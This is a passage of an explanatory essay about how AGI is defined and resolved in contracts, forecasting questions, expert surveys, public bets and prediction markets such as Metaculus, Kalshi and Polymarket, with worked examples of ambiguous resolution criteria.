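
Press reports in February 2026 described another AGI condition, under which part of Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI would arrive only if OpenAI reached AGI or went public. Foley gives the planned total as $50 billion but mentions neither condition, and the joint statement by Microsoft and OpenAI that month does not discuss Amazon's terms. Without the contract's wording, the condition is best treated as unconfirmed.

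If the reports are accurate, a dispute is much less likely because either a public offering or AGI would trigger the payment. Anyone can check whether a company's shares trade on a stock exchange. OpenAI would need to argue about AGI only if it wanted the money before a public offering, and Amazon could refuse a doubtful declaration and wait for the offering. The AGI condition is vague, but it gives OpenAI an additional chance to be paid without making the whole deal depend on a definition.

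OpenAI would have the same incentive as under its contract with Microsoft, since in both cases a declaration leaves it with more money. Amazon would have a reason to object, because it would have to pay. If a company signed several such contracts, one declaration could affect all of them, though each contract might define AGI differently and have different people ruling on it.

### The Windfall Clause

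A contract can also tie obligations to AI's economic effects without mentioning AGI. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any profits that reach an extraordinary share of world output. The commitment is meant to spread the gains if one company earns more than any company has before.

Suppose a company promises to pay 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion. A company with a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe 20% of the extra $300 billion, or $60 billion, and one with a profit of $1.1 trillion would owe nothing. The reported $100 billion test is about one-twelfth of this threshold. A threshold set as a share of output also rises with prices and economic growth, whereas a fixed sum becomes easier to reach over time.

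Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly used profit as a proxy for AGI, but the Windfall Clause is about profit itself. If a company earned $1.5 trillion from software that nobody would call intelligent, payment would still be appropriate because the company would have an enormous windfall to share.

The company would have a reason to reduce its reported profits, for example by moving them to an affiliate that had not signed or by spending them on expansion. Accountants and tax authorities have had mixed success against such methods, but they know what to look for. A greater weakness is that profit may not reflect important changes. Competition could pass most of the gains from AGI to customers, so that no single company crossed the threshold. A dangerous system might also exist for years before it earned much, so the clause would work poorly as a safety trigger.

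It also matters who can enforce the promise. Microsoft and OpenAI could drop their AGI clause because both agreed to do so. If a company makes a windfall promise only to its own shareholders or a friendly foundation, they may be just as willing to drop it when payment is due. To prevent this, the contract would have to give an independent beneficiary the right to sue and require its consent to any change.

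## How much does the definition change a forecast?

Forecasters can't drop the term AGI, as Microsoft and OpenAI could from their contract once it became inconvenient, because people want them to predict when AGI will arrive. When two forecasters give different dates, they may disagree about how quickly AI will improve, or they may be using the same name for different events.

### The clairvoyance test

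Decision analysts check the wording of a question by imagining a clairvoyant who can see everything that will happen but can't read the questioner's mind. A question is well posed if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the questioner meant. "Will it rain in Paris tomorrow?" nearly passes, but the clairvoyant might ask whether a few drops in one suburb count. The questioner can fix this by naming a weather station and a minimum amount of rain.

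The question "Will there be AGI by 2030?" is too vague for even a clairvoyant to answer reliably. Suppose the clairvoyant looks ahead to December 2029 and sees a system that outperforms people in 60% of office jobs, costs more than the workers in a third of those jobs, can't fold a shirt and exists only inside one company's laboratory. Despite knowing everything about this system, the clairvoyant would still have to ask how many jobs are enough, whether physical work counts, whether the price matters and whether an unreleased system qualifies. The deadline is also unclear, since "by 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends.

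A question can pass this test and still be impossible for people to settle. If it asks whether any system anywhere will reach some level of ability, a secret military project could meet the definition. The clairvoyant would know, but the people resolving the question might never hear about it. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoids this by asking when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced".

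A question can also be clear enough for a clairvoyant to answer without being very informative. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that it was AGI. The question resolved as "no", but it was about what OpenAI would say, so the answer is weak evidence of what GPT-5 could do.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and each defines it by four tests. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The harder one omits "weakly" from its title. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses an older version of that question's criteria.

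| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a large question set |
| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section | At least 90% on interview-level programming problems, counting one answer to each |
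| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the game Montezuma's Revenge | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a person knows that "it" is the trophy. The system has to take the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. It also has to learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. In this 1980s Atari game, a player can wander for a long time without scoring.

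For general AI, the question set covers dozens of school, university and professional subjects. The programming criterion counts only the system's top answer, so a developer can't generate many programs and submit the best. In the robotics test, the system must assemble a model car from instructions written for people, but it may use whatever mechanical hands suit the job.

Both questions also require a unified system. It must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress while it builds the car. This rules out a bundle of four specialised programs behind one menu.

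Six of the eight criteria have a score or a physical result that a third party could check without much interpretation. The other two are Turing tests, which rely on human judges, and the experiments with GPT-4.5 showed how much the result depends on who the judges are and what they ask. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four criteria for weakly general AI because it is the only adversarial one, in which a judge tries to identify the system as a machine.

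Another problem with the Loebner criterion is that nobody runs the competition any more. The Silver Prize was for a program that could pass as human in a text conversation, and nobody won it. Metaculus's administrators have said they read the criterion as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Under the written criteria for general AI, judges must ask difficult questions and try to unmask the machine, but the administrators decide whether a particular test was well designed.

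The general AI question resolves as soon as someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it could meet them, or a committee decides by majority vote. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author. Brockman's remarks about Astra would not have been enough to resolve the question, because he did not claim that Astra could build a model Ferrari.

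In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. Each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. The middle 50% of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

The start of the first range is odd because it means forecasters put about a quarter of the probability on dates that had already passed. Some may not have updated their forecasts. Others may expect the resolver to decide later that an existing system had met the criteria, in which case they could be right without any further progress in AI.

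### Meeting the letter or the spirit

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick counted three of the four criteria for weakly general AI as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. The forecasting question was still open eight months later.

His count is generous if the question is read strictly. The question asks for one system that does everything, but three different models earned the three passes. GPT-4.5 passed with students and paid participants as judges, who were hardly the well-informed, adversarial judges that Metaculus has in mind. OpenAI reported a score below 80% for GPT-3 on Winogrande, a harder set of Winograd schemas. GPT-4 probably did well enough on the SAT, but outsiders can't check how many SAT exams were in its training data.

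Mollick still has a point, since a newer model would almost certainly do well on both the pronouns and the mathematics. The limit on SAT exams was meant to stop a system from memorising the test, but it may now exclude nearly every model trained on a large part of the public internet, however good at mathematics. An AI company also has little commercial reason to make its best model learn a 1980s video game under the stated conditions. A system could therefore have the intended abilities for years without satisfying the question's wording, because its training data broke the SAT limit or because nobody had tried it on the game.

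A narrowly trained system could also pass most of the tests. An engineer could take one language model and train it further on pronoun puzzles, exam mathematics and Montezuma's Revenge. It would count as a single system that can talk about all three, but the extra training might make it worse at everything else. The Turing test is the main obstacle to this approach, which is a good reason to keep it despite its vagueness.

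The general AI question has similar gaps. A system that could do every office job but had never controlled a robot would not meet its criteria. Hardly anyone could average 90% across subjects from law to physics, so the knowledge criterion requires more than ordinary human ability. The written criteria reflect this indirectly, since they require only that each task be "completable by at least some humans".

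Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market about this gap. When the Metaculus question resolves, the market's creator will look at the system responsible. The market resolves "no" if the creator is comfortable calling that system AGI, and "yes" otherwise. It has stood at 76%, but with only seven traders, that figure is weak evidence. The design is more interesting than the number because it uses a person's judgment of the actual system to check whether a measurable criterion identified AGI.

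### The AI Impacts surveys

The best evidence on how wording affects forecasts comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research organization. It questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The survey randomly assigned respondents to one of two descriptions of human-level AI, so the two groups should hold much the same views on average.

AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" comes when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions are about what machines could do, whether or not employers would use them.

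The median year was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The difference is 69 years, and it goes in the wrong direction. An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task, it seems they must be able to do every occupation. Let T be the year when machines can do every task and O the year when they can do every occupation. Then O cannot be later than T, and for any year y

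P(O ≤ y) ≥ P(T ≤ y).

For example, someone who gives "every task" a 50% chance by 2047 should give "every occupation" at least a 50% chance by then. The respondents as a group gave it less than 50%. They were also inconsistent about earlier years, giving "every task" a 10% chance by 2027 but "every occupation" a 10% chance only by 2037.

The answers could be consistent if an occupation is more than a collection of tasks. A head teacher, for example, also has to decide which tasks matter each day and take the blame when something goes wrong. But deciding what to do next is arguably a task too, and the survey tells respondents to ignore any advantage that comes only from being human, such as eligibility for a jury.

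A psychological explanation seems more likely. "Every task" is abstract, so researchers may picture tasks that AI already does or nearly does, whereas "every occupation" prompts them to look for exceptions. AI Impacts strengthened this effect by asking the occupations group about particular jobs first, including surgeon and AI researcher. Also, only the tasks group was told to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. Because the questionnaires differed in more than their definitions, the definitions may not account for the whole 69-year difference.

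Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler reconciliation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND. They write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a long delay, but the AI Impacts survey's definition requires only that the machines could be built. Some respondents may have made the same mistake and forecast when the machines would be deployed, not when they could be built.

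Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Some respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a certain probability, such as 50%, while others gave the probability that it would arrive within a certain number of years. Both describe the same belief, but Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

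The published medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts first fit a continuous curve to the few points each person gave, and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement calls, which matter most for distant dates. If a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years and 30% within 50, a Weibull curve and a lognormal curve can both pass exactly through those points, but the Weibull puts the 50% mark about 120 years away and the lognormal about 152. The respondent's answers give no reason to prefer either curve, so a date such as 2116 depends partly on which one the analysts chose.

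In the next survey, the researchers gave earlier dates, but the gap between the wordings remained. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median year of 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, a gap of 56 years. The survey team said it was unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and in how the questions were asked probably contribute.

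The fourth survey's sample has weaknesses that affect both dates. About 10% of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less in the conferences and journals AI Impacts drew its list from. The answers were also collected four months before o3 and 21 months before Astra. These are good reasons to doubt that 2042 is the best available forecast, but they don't explain the gap between the wordings, because random assignment gave both groups the same weaknesses.

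Using these two numbers, one journalist could accurately report that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people at everything by 2042, and another that the same researchers don't expect machines to be able to do every job until almost 2100. The size of the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind before they read the question.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, dealt with the definition differently by asking members of an expert panel what they expect the panel itself to conclude about AGI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the group, made up of computer scientists, economists and other specialists who answer regular surveys about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panellists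 will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

The condition is easy to drop when quoting the result. Someone who gives an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and a median of 2050 if it happens, gives only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. Their overall chance reaches 50% some years later. (A panel's medians don't have to combine in exactly this way, but the direction is the same.)

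The institute gives its panellists a demanding definition, under which the AI has to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the question is settled by whether most of the panel agree that this has happened, so it is a forecast of whether a named group will recognise the milestone.

A panel vote passes the clairvoyance test rather well, because a clairvoyant who couldn't decide whether a system was AGI could still count the votes. As with any standard, the panellists in 2045 can also consider things nobody thought of in 2026, such as a model that aces every test but forgets its instructions after a week.

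The drawback is that the forecast depends on the panel's behaviour as well as on AI progress. Suppose that, of 100 panellists, 20 accept in 2030 that AGI exists, another 30 accept it by 2040, and the 51st accepts it in 2046. The correct answer is 2046, although half the panel had been convinced for six years. Even a forecaster who is confident about the technology has to guess how stubborn the remaining panellists will be. The answer also depends on who is on the panel, since members will retire and die, and the institute will have to choose their replacements.

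In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when AGI would arrive, and 22.3% answered that it already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. That standard is easier to meet than 90th-percentile performance in every non-physical occupation, so the institute's panel would probably be further from a majority than these researchers were.

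Naming the group that decides whether a milestone has been reached matters a great deal. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required "industry experts" to agree that it had been, but didn't list the experts or say how many had to agree. One trader refused to bet, saying that people in the industry are biased. In Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI*, the creator planned to repeat a public poll every year until more than half of the respondents said "yes", reasoning that nobody knows which of the proposed criteria people will eventually settle on. This is a fair argument for asking whether people think AGI has arrived, but the result of an open poll depends on who chooses to vote, and a fixed panel at least prevents an influx of new voters from changing it.

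In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, take nearly the opposite approach. They forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could take over all the coding work of a company trying to build AGI. The target covers only coding at such a company, so robots, lawyers and model cars are irrelevant to it. The company's leaders should also be able to tell fairly quickly whether they still need their programmers.

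The narrower target suits forecasters who expect automated coding to speed up AI research and want to know when that might begin. It is a poor substitute for AGI in forecasting whether a hospital will still need nurses. People could also disagree about whether the target has been met, because an AI that writes most of a company's code has not necessarily replaced the programmers, who may spend their time deciding what it should write and checking the result. Outsiders may have to rely on the company's own account, which again raises the problem that whoever declares the milestone has a stake in it.

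### Comparing forecasts from different sources

Forecasts about AGI often appear side by side. For example, Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of a dashboard that shows median years from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, a real-money exchange. Readers can easily mistake such a display for several opinions about one event. The forecasts below differ in definition, respondents and date, often in all three.

| Source | What has to happen | Date of forecast | Median |
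|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of its expert panel agree that AGI exists | April to May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | One system meets the "weakly general" criteria | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus | One system meets the "general" criteria | October 2026 | November 2030 |

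The institute's experts answered a harder question than Metaculus users did, and answered it several months earlier, before Astra came out. Their forecast also includes the time it takes to persuade a majority. For these reasons, the table doesn't show that the experts are 20 years more cautious than Metaculus users.

Some pairs of forecasts come closer to differing in only one respect. The two Metaculus questions share a platform and a date, and probably many forecasters, so most of the 38 months between their medians comes from the criteria. The institute's experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same survey, and their forecasts differ by three years. The forecast for a single question can also change by a similar amount over time. In June 2026 the Metaculus medians were June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for general AI. Over the next four months, the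 first moved about ten months earlier and the second 27 months earlier.

Manifold's copy of the general AI question has shown an expected year of 2036, although it uses the older Metaculus criteria. This might be because Manifold has different traders, or because its figure is an average. A few traders who put some probability on the 2080s can make an average much later without changing the median.

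Better definitions would not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues conclude that much of it reflects different definitions and targets, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different views. Their report reviews existing forecasts and is mostly the work of language models under human direction, so it isn't independent evidence. Its conclusion is still plausible, because two people who agree exactly on what an automated coder is can disagree about whether present methods will produce one.

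### Precision and relevance

Metaculus also asks for the highest score that any system will achieve on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles from ARC Prize, before 2027. In late October 2026 the median was 96.5%, and the middle half of the probability lay between 94.4% and 98.3%. The question is precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without clarification, and the forecasters almost agree. But few people outside the field need the answer. They want to know whether they will keep their jobs or whether AI will become dangerous, and a puzzle score is only weak evidence about either.

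Writers of forecasting questions face this trade-off constantly. Each detail that makes a question easier to settle also ties it to something slightly different from what people wanted to know. For example, a Metaculus question uses a particular model Ferrari to test whether AI can act in the physical world, because the broader question is too vague to score. The criterion can be checked, but a forecaster could be right about robots' general progress and still get the question about the model car wrong.

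Questions about what happens after AGI can have the same problem. Metaculus asks what share of the American population will be in work five years after AGI. The median forecast is 39.7%, far below the present level of about 60%. Only 28 people have answered, but they evidently have a very powerful system in mind. If a narrower system met the criteria for AGI on a technicality, the five years would still begin, and employment might hardly change.

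The usual remedy is to ask several precise questions together. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander separates AI's ability from its use. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then defines a "diffusion gap" as the time from that point until AI does half of those jobs, and gives a 50% chance that it will be less than 10 years. A reader who thinks he is too optimistic can say whether they disagree about the technology or about how fast employers will adopt it.

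The medians of two forecasts don't generally add, so adding 10 years to 2034 doesn't show that Alexander expects AI to do half of knowledge work by 2044. Both of his forecasts have a long tail of late dates, which tends to push the median of the total later. The two periods may also be connected, since an AI that arrives early because progress is fast might speed up its own adoption.

Asking more questions can show where two people really differ. In this invented example, a yes-or-no question about AGI would have suggested that Ana and Ben disagree about the technology in general.

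| By the end of 2030 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes 90% of a fixed set of office projects without help | 80% | 75% |
| A robot makes coffee in ten unfamiliar homes | 65% | 20% |
| The share of Americans in work falls by five percentage points | 30% | 5% |
| Most members of a named panel say that AGI exists | 60% | 15% |

They nearly agree about office work. Ben is much more doubtful about robots, and he probably expects the panel to care about them. If the robots succeed in 2028 and the panel still says no, both will learn more than who won, which is all they would have learned from a single question about AGI.

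The panel question is worth including because it is the closest to what people mean by AGI, though the other three can be settled without asking anyone's opinion. Forecasters can connect the questions by estimating how likely the panel is to say yes if the robot makes the coffee, and how likely if it doesn't. If the two probabilities are almost the same, forecasters learn little from the coffee test about AGI as the panel understands it, and the writer can replace it with a more informative test.

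Asking a set of questions takes more work than asking about AGI, and the set can still leave out the ability that turns out to matter. The answers also don't give a single date unless Ana and Ben agree on how much weight to give the office projects relative to the coffee task.

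## What happens when the outcome of a bet or market is disputed?

If Ana and Ben bet money on their forecasts, one of them may have a reason to argue that the robot's tenth kitchen wasn't really unfamiliar. People have had similar arguments over AI bets as small as $100.

### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader of his blog $100 that image generators would learn to combine details correctly within three years. The best systems could then draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but might put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user wanted it on the fox. The bet listed five prompts, including one for a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, and the best available model would make ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced at least one image with every detail right.

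Alexander claimed victory after only three months, using images from Google's Imagen. Google wasn't letting Imagen draw people, so the prompts used robots instead, and Alexander judged the results himself. Readers objected to the robots and disputed whether the images got the details right, and he withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he claimed victory again with images from GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model.

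Allowing ten attempts made the test generous, even though an image had to get "every detail" right. A model that gets a scene right in one image out of ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and about a 77% chance of managing this on three or more of the five prompts. Alexander could have won with a model that was wrong nine times out of ten, which is probably not what most people mean by learning to combine details.

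The early claim did little harm because the bet had almost three years left and better models were on the way. A market that had paid out on that claim in September 2022 would have had to recover the money from the winners.

### Who marked the mathematics exam

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. Both published probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes Christiano's probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. A gold medal is moderate evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he considered it at least twice as likely as Christiano did. The absence of one would have favoured Christiano's view only slightly, by about 0.92 to 0.84.

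Christiano and Yudkowsky had taken the idea from a public challenge that required the AI to be open source before the contest began. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and stood by his probability that the technical capability would exist. Manifold's market instead paid out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano's acknowledgment would have been more convincing, because he would have been conceding a point rather than claiming one, as Yudkowsky would have been.

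Traders began to argue about the terms well before the 2025 contest. One wanted to test a new OpenAI model on the 2024 problems and count a gold-medal score if the model had never seen them. Another replied that the AI had to exist before the contest it was tested on, and bet 10,000 units of Manifold's play money on "no". A third worried that one of the two researchers might claim to have been right in spirit but wrong by the letter of the bet. Christiano then told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

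In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42. Three former IMO medallists had marked the answers for OpenAI. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score, but the contest's own markers had marked its answers. The threshold for gold was 35, so losing one point would have reduced either result to silver. A Google DeepMind researcher argued that nobody could claim a medal without using the organisers' marking guidelines, which are not public.

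He worked for a competitor, but his objection was reasonable. OpenAI published its model's proofs, so any mathematician could check them. But a marker also has to decide how many points to deduct for a small gap in an argument, and here a single point mattered. Google DeepMind's result made the issue less important for the market, because one gold medal was enough. If OpenAI's claim had been the only one, the answer might have depended on whether traders trusted three people OpenAI had chosen. Manifold resolved the market on 9 December, more than four months after the announcements.

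### Rules for a Turing test before 2030

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity. Their rules are much more detailed than Alexander's. Three judges each interview four candidates, one machine and three people, by text message for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of conversation, compared with the five minutes Jones and Bergen allowed. A three-member committee oversees the test. Kapor and Kurzweil, or people they name, fill two of the seats and choose the third member.

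The machine must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must say it is human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

Even a machine that imitated a person perfectly could fail Kapor and Kurzweil's test. If their judges recognised humans only 67% of the time, as in Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, a machine as convincing as a person would convince at least two of the three judges about 75% of the time. The ranking requirement is harder to meet. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart, the order would depend on luck and the machine would pass only somewhat more than half the time, with ties helping it a little. Two-hour interviews should reduce the judges' errors, but the rules still favour Kapor unless a machine's makers can try more than once.

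Kapor and Kurzweil are unlikely to argue about how to run the test, because the rules of their bet are detailed. They may still argue about what a pass shows, since both the judges and the human candidates affect the result.

### Ten tasks instead of one verdict

Marcus and Brundage avoided a single overall judgement by listing ten tasks in their bet. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

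Some of the tasks are fairly easy to check, such as converting written mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify, or writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Others need taste or expert judgement, including three that require a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. Even if AI did the other seven tasks, Brundage would still need one of these three to win. A panel of judges decides, so the bet could depend on whether the panel thinks a screenplay is good enough.

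This is still better than asking the panel whether AGI exists, because Marcus and Brundage would know which screenplay they disagreed about and could show it to people with no stake in the bet.

### Markets that pay when a company says "AGI"

Two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, have tried to avoid the problem of judging AI. They instead pay traders when a company announces AGI. Under Polymarket's terms, as reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), traders who buy "yes" win if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by the end of 2026 that it has created an AGI.

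Kalshi has offered one market on when OpenAI will achieve AGI and another on when any company will. The OpenAI terms, as reproduced in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, contain little more than a requirement that OpenAI announce it has attained AGI. The terms for any company are stricter, according to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*. The company must officially and explicitly announce that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count. These terms also list more than 20 sources that can verify the outcome, including the company itself and Reuters.

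Like Metaculus's old question about GPT-5, these markets depend on what a company says rather than what its models can do. A company could build AGI and keep quiet to avoid regulators' attention, or announce AGI early to impress investors. On Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one trader thought the answer would be "no" for years because of the reported condition that OpenAI first earn $100 billion in profit. Another replied that OpenAI only had to claim it. Both were trying to predict the company's behaviour, which can change even when its models don't. For example, the end of the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft probably made an announcement more likely.

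The speaker can also decide the outcome on purpose. At the end of an earnings call, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, read out a list of words, including "Bitcoin", because traders had bet on whether anyone would say them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* puts the size of that market at about $50,000 and reports that Armstrong later called his remarks trolling. Polymarket's AGI market was not much larger, with $78,000 in total trading by early June 2026. An OpenAI executive would have far more to lose from a false announcement than Armstrong did from reading out the list. Employees could also profit from knowing in advance what the company planned to say. Kalshi's terms forbid trading on confidential information, and The Information reported that companies were hurrying to stop their staff from doing it.

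Markets on AGI announcements are small by the standards of these exchanges. In 2025, about 1,000 traders traded a total of $358,000 on an earlier version of Polymarket's OpenAI question, according to Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025*. Near the end, "yes" sold for a tenth of a cent.

Prices in thin markets can be inconsistent. In a September 2026 snapshot, prices implied a 77% chance of an AGI announcement before October 2028 but only a 46% chance before January 2031. This is incoherent, because anything that happens before October 2028 also happens before January 2031. If both contracts had the same terms, a trader could have bought "no" on the earlier date for 23 cents and "yes" on the later one for 46 cents. Together they would have cost 69 cents and paid at least a dollar whatever happened, by October 2028 at the latest. In a busy market, traders would quickly exploit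 this gap and close it. Trading here was thin, so the displayed prices may have been old, or too few people may have been willing to trade at them, and neither figure should count as a serious forecast.

### Did Brockman announce AGI?

Brockman's remarks at the Astra briefing in September 2026 are a good test of these terms. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

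A trader who had bought "yes" on Polymarket could reasonably argue that the statement by OpenAI's president counted as an announcement, because he is an official representative and told journalists at an official briefing that he thought the company had reached the milestone. Polymarket's wording doesn't require a press release. A trader who had bought "no" could answer that an opinion is not an announcement and that, as Business Standard noted, the launch materials made no formal claim. The "no" reading seems better, but not by much.

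Some other markets would have treated the same words differently.

| Market | Who has to speak | What they have to say | Would Brockman's words count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, by the end of 2026 | OpenAI or an official representative | That it has created an AGI | Probably not |
| Kalshi, OpenAI only | OpenAI | That it has attained AGI | Probably not |
| Kalshi, any company | A company, officially | Explicitly, that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI | No, on a natural reading |
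| Manifold, during 2025 | OpenAI or a top executive | A claim to have achieved AGI | Probably, if he had spoken in 2025 |

The Manifold market named Brockman as an example of an executive whose claim would be enough. If he had said the same thing a year earlier, traders in that market would have had good reason to expect a payout, while Polymarket's would have argued over whether the word "announces" covered his statement. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* also accepted statements from key executives, and it resolved "no" on 8 August 2025, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.

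Huang's post a few days after the briefing should not count for the market on any company, because Kalshi's terms require a company to say that it has achieved AGI itself. This holds even though Fox Business, one of Kalshi's listed sources, covered the post in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). His remark in March, "We've achieved AGI", is closer to the required wording, but it would count only if "we" meant Nvidia, not the industry or humanity, and if a podcast interview is an official announcement.

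Polymarket's terms also don't specify what happens if their two sources conflict. The main source is official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting "will also be used". ClearMarket gave the question a C for clarity, partly because of this gap. *When prediction markets fail*, by a16z crypto, which invests in cryptocurrency companies, describes an earlier conflict in a market on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. More than $6 million depended on which kind of source the market followed. In the AGI market, newspapers might report an announcement that OpenAI denied making, or doubt one that it had made.

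### How Kalshi and Polymarket rule on disputes

At Kalshi, a staff member decides whether events have met the terms. This is quick and gives traders somebody to complain to, but it means the company interprets rules it wrote.

Polymarket resolves its markets through a system built on a cryptocurrency called UMA. Someone on an approved list proposes an answer, which stands unless another person challenges it. If a dispute continues, people who own UMA tokens vote, and those on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. The system relies on the truth being the easiest answer for voters to settle on when each tries to guess what the others will choose. Owners also have a longer-term reason to vote honestly, because their tokens lose value if people stop trusting the system.

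This works well for a football score but less well for a borderline case. Suppose a voter thinks Brockman did announce AGI but sees an 80% chance that most other voters will say he didn't. If they vote honestly, they will probably be on the losing side. Polymarket's voters are therefore partly forecasting one another, much as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts have to forecast their own panel.

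The best-known dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. He wears military-style clothing and had vowed not to put on a suit until the war ended, so Polymarket offered bets on whether he would. In 2025 he came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers that the BBC and other outlets called a suit. According to a16z crypto, traders had bet more than $200 million, and the market first resolved "yes" but flipped to "no" after token holders disputed the result. Alexander adds that voters changed sides several times, because they had to follow both earlier rulings, which had found that a similar jacket was not a suit, and the media, which had begun to use the word "suit".

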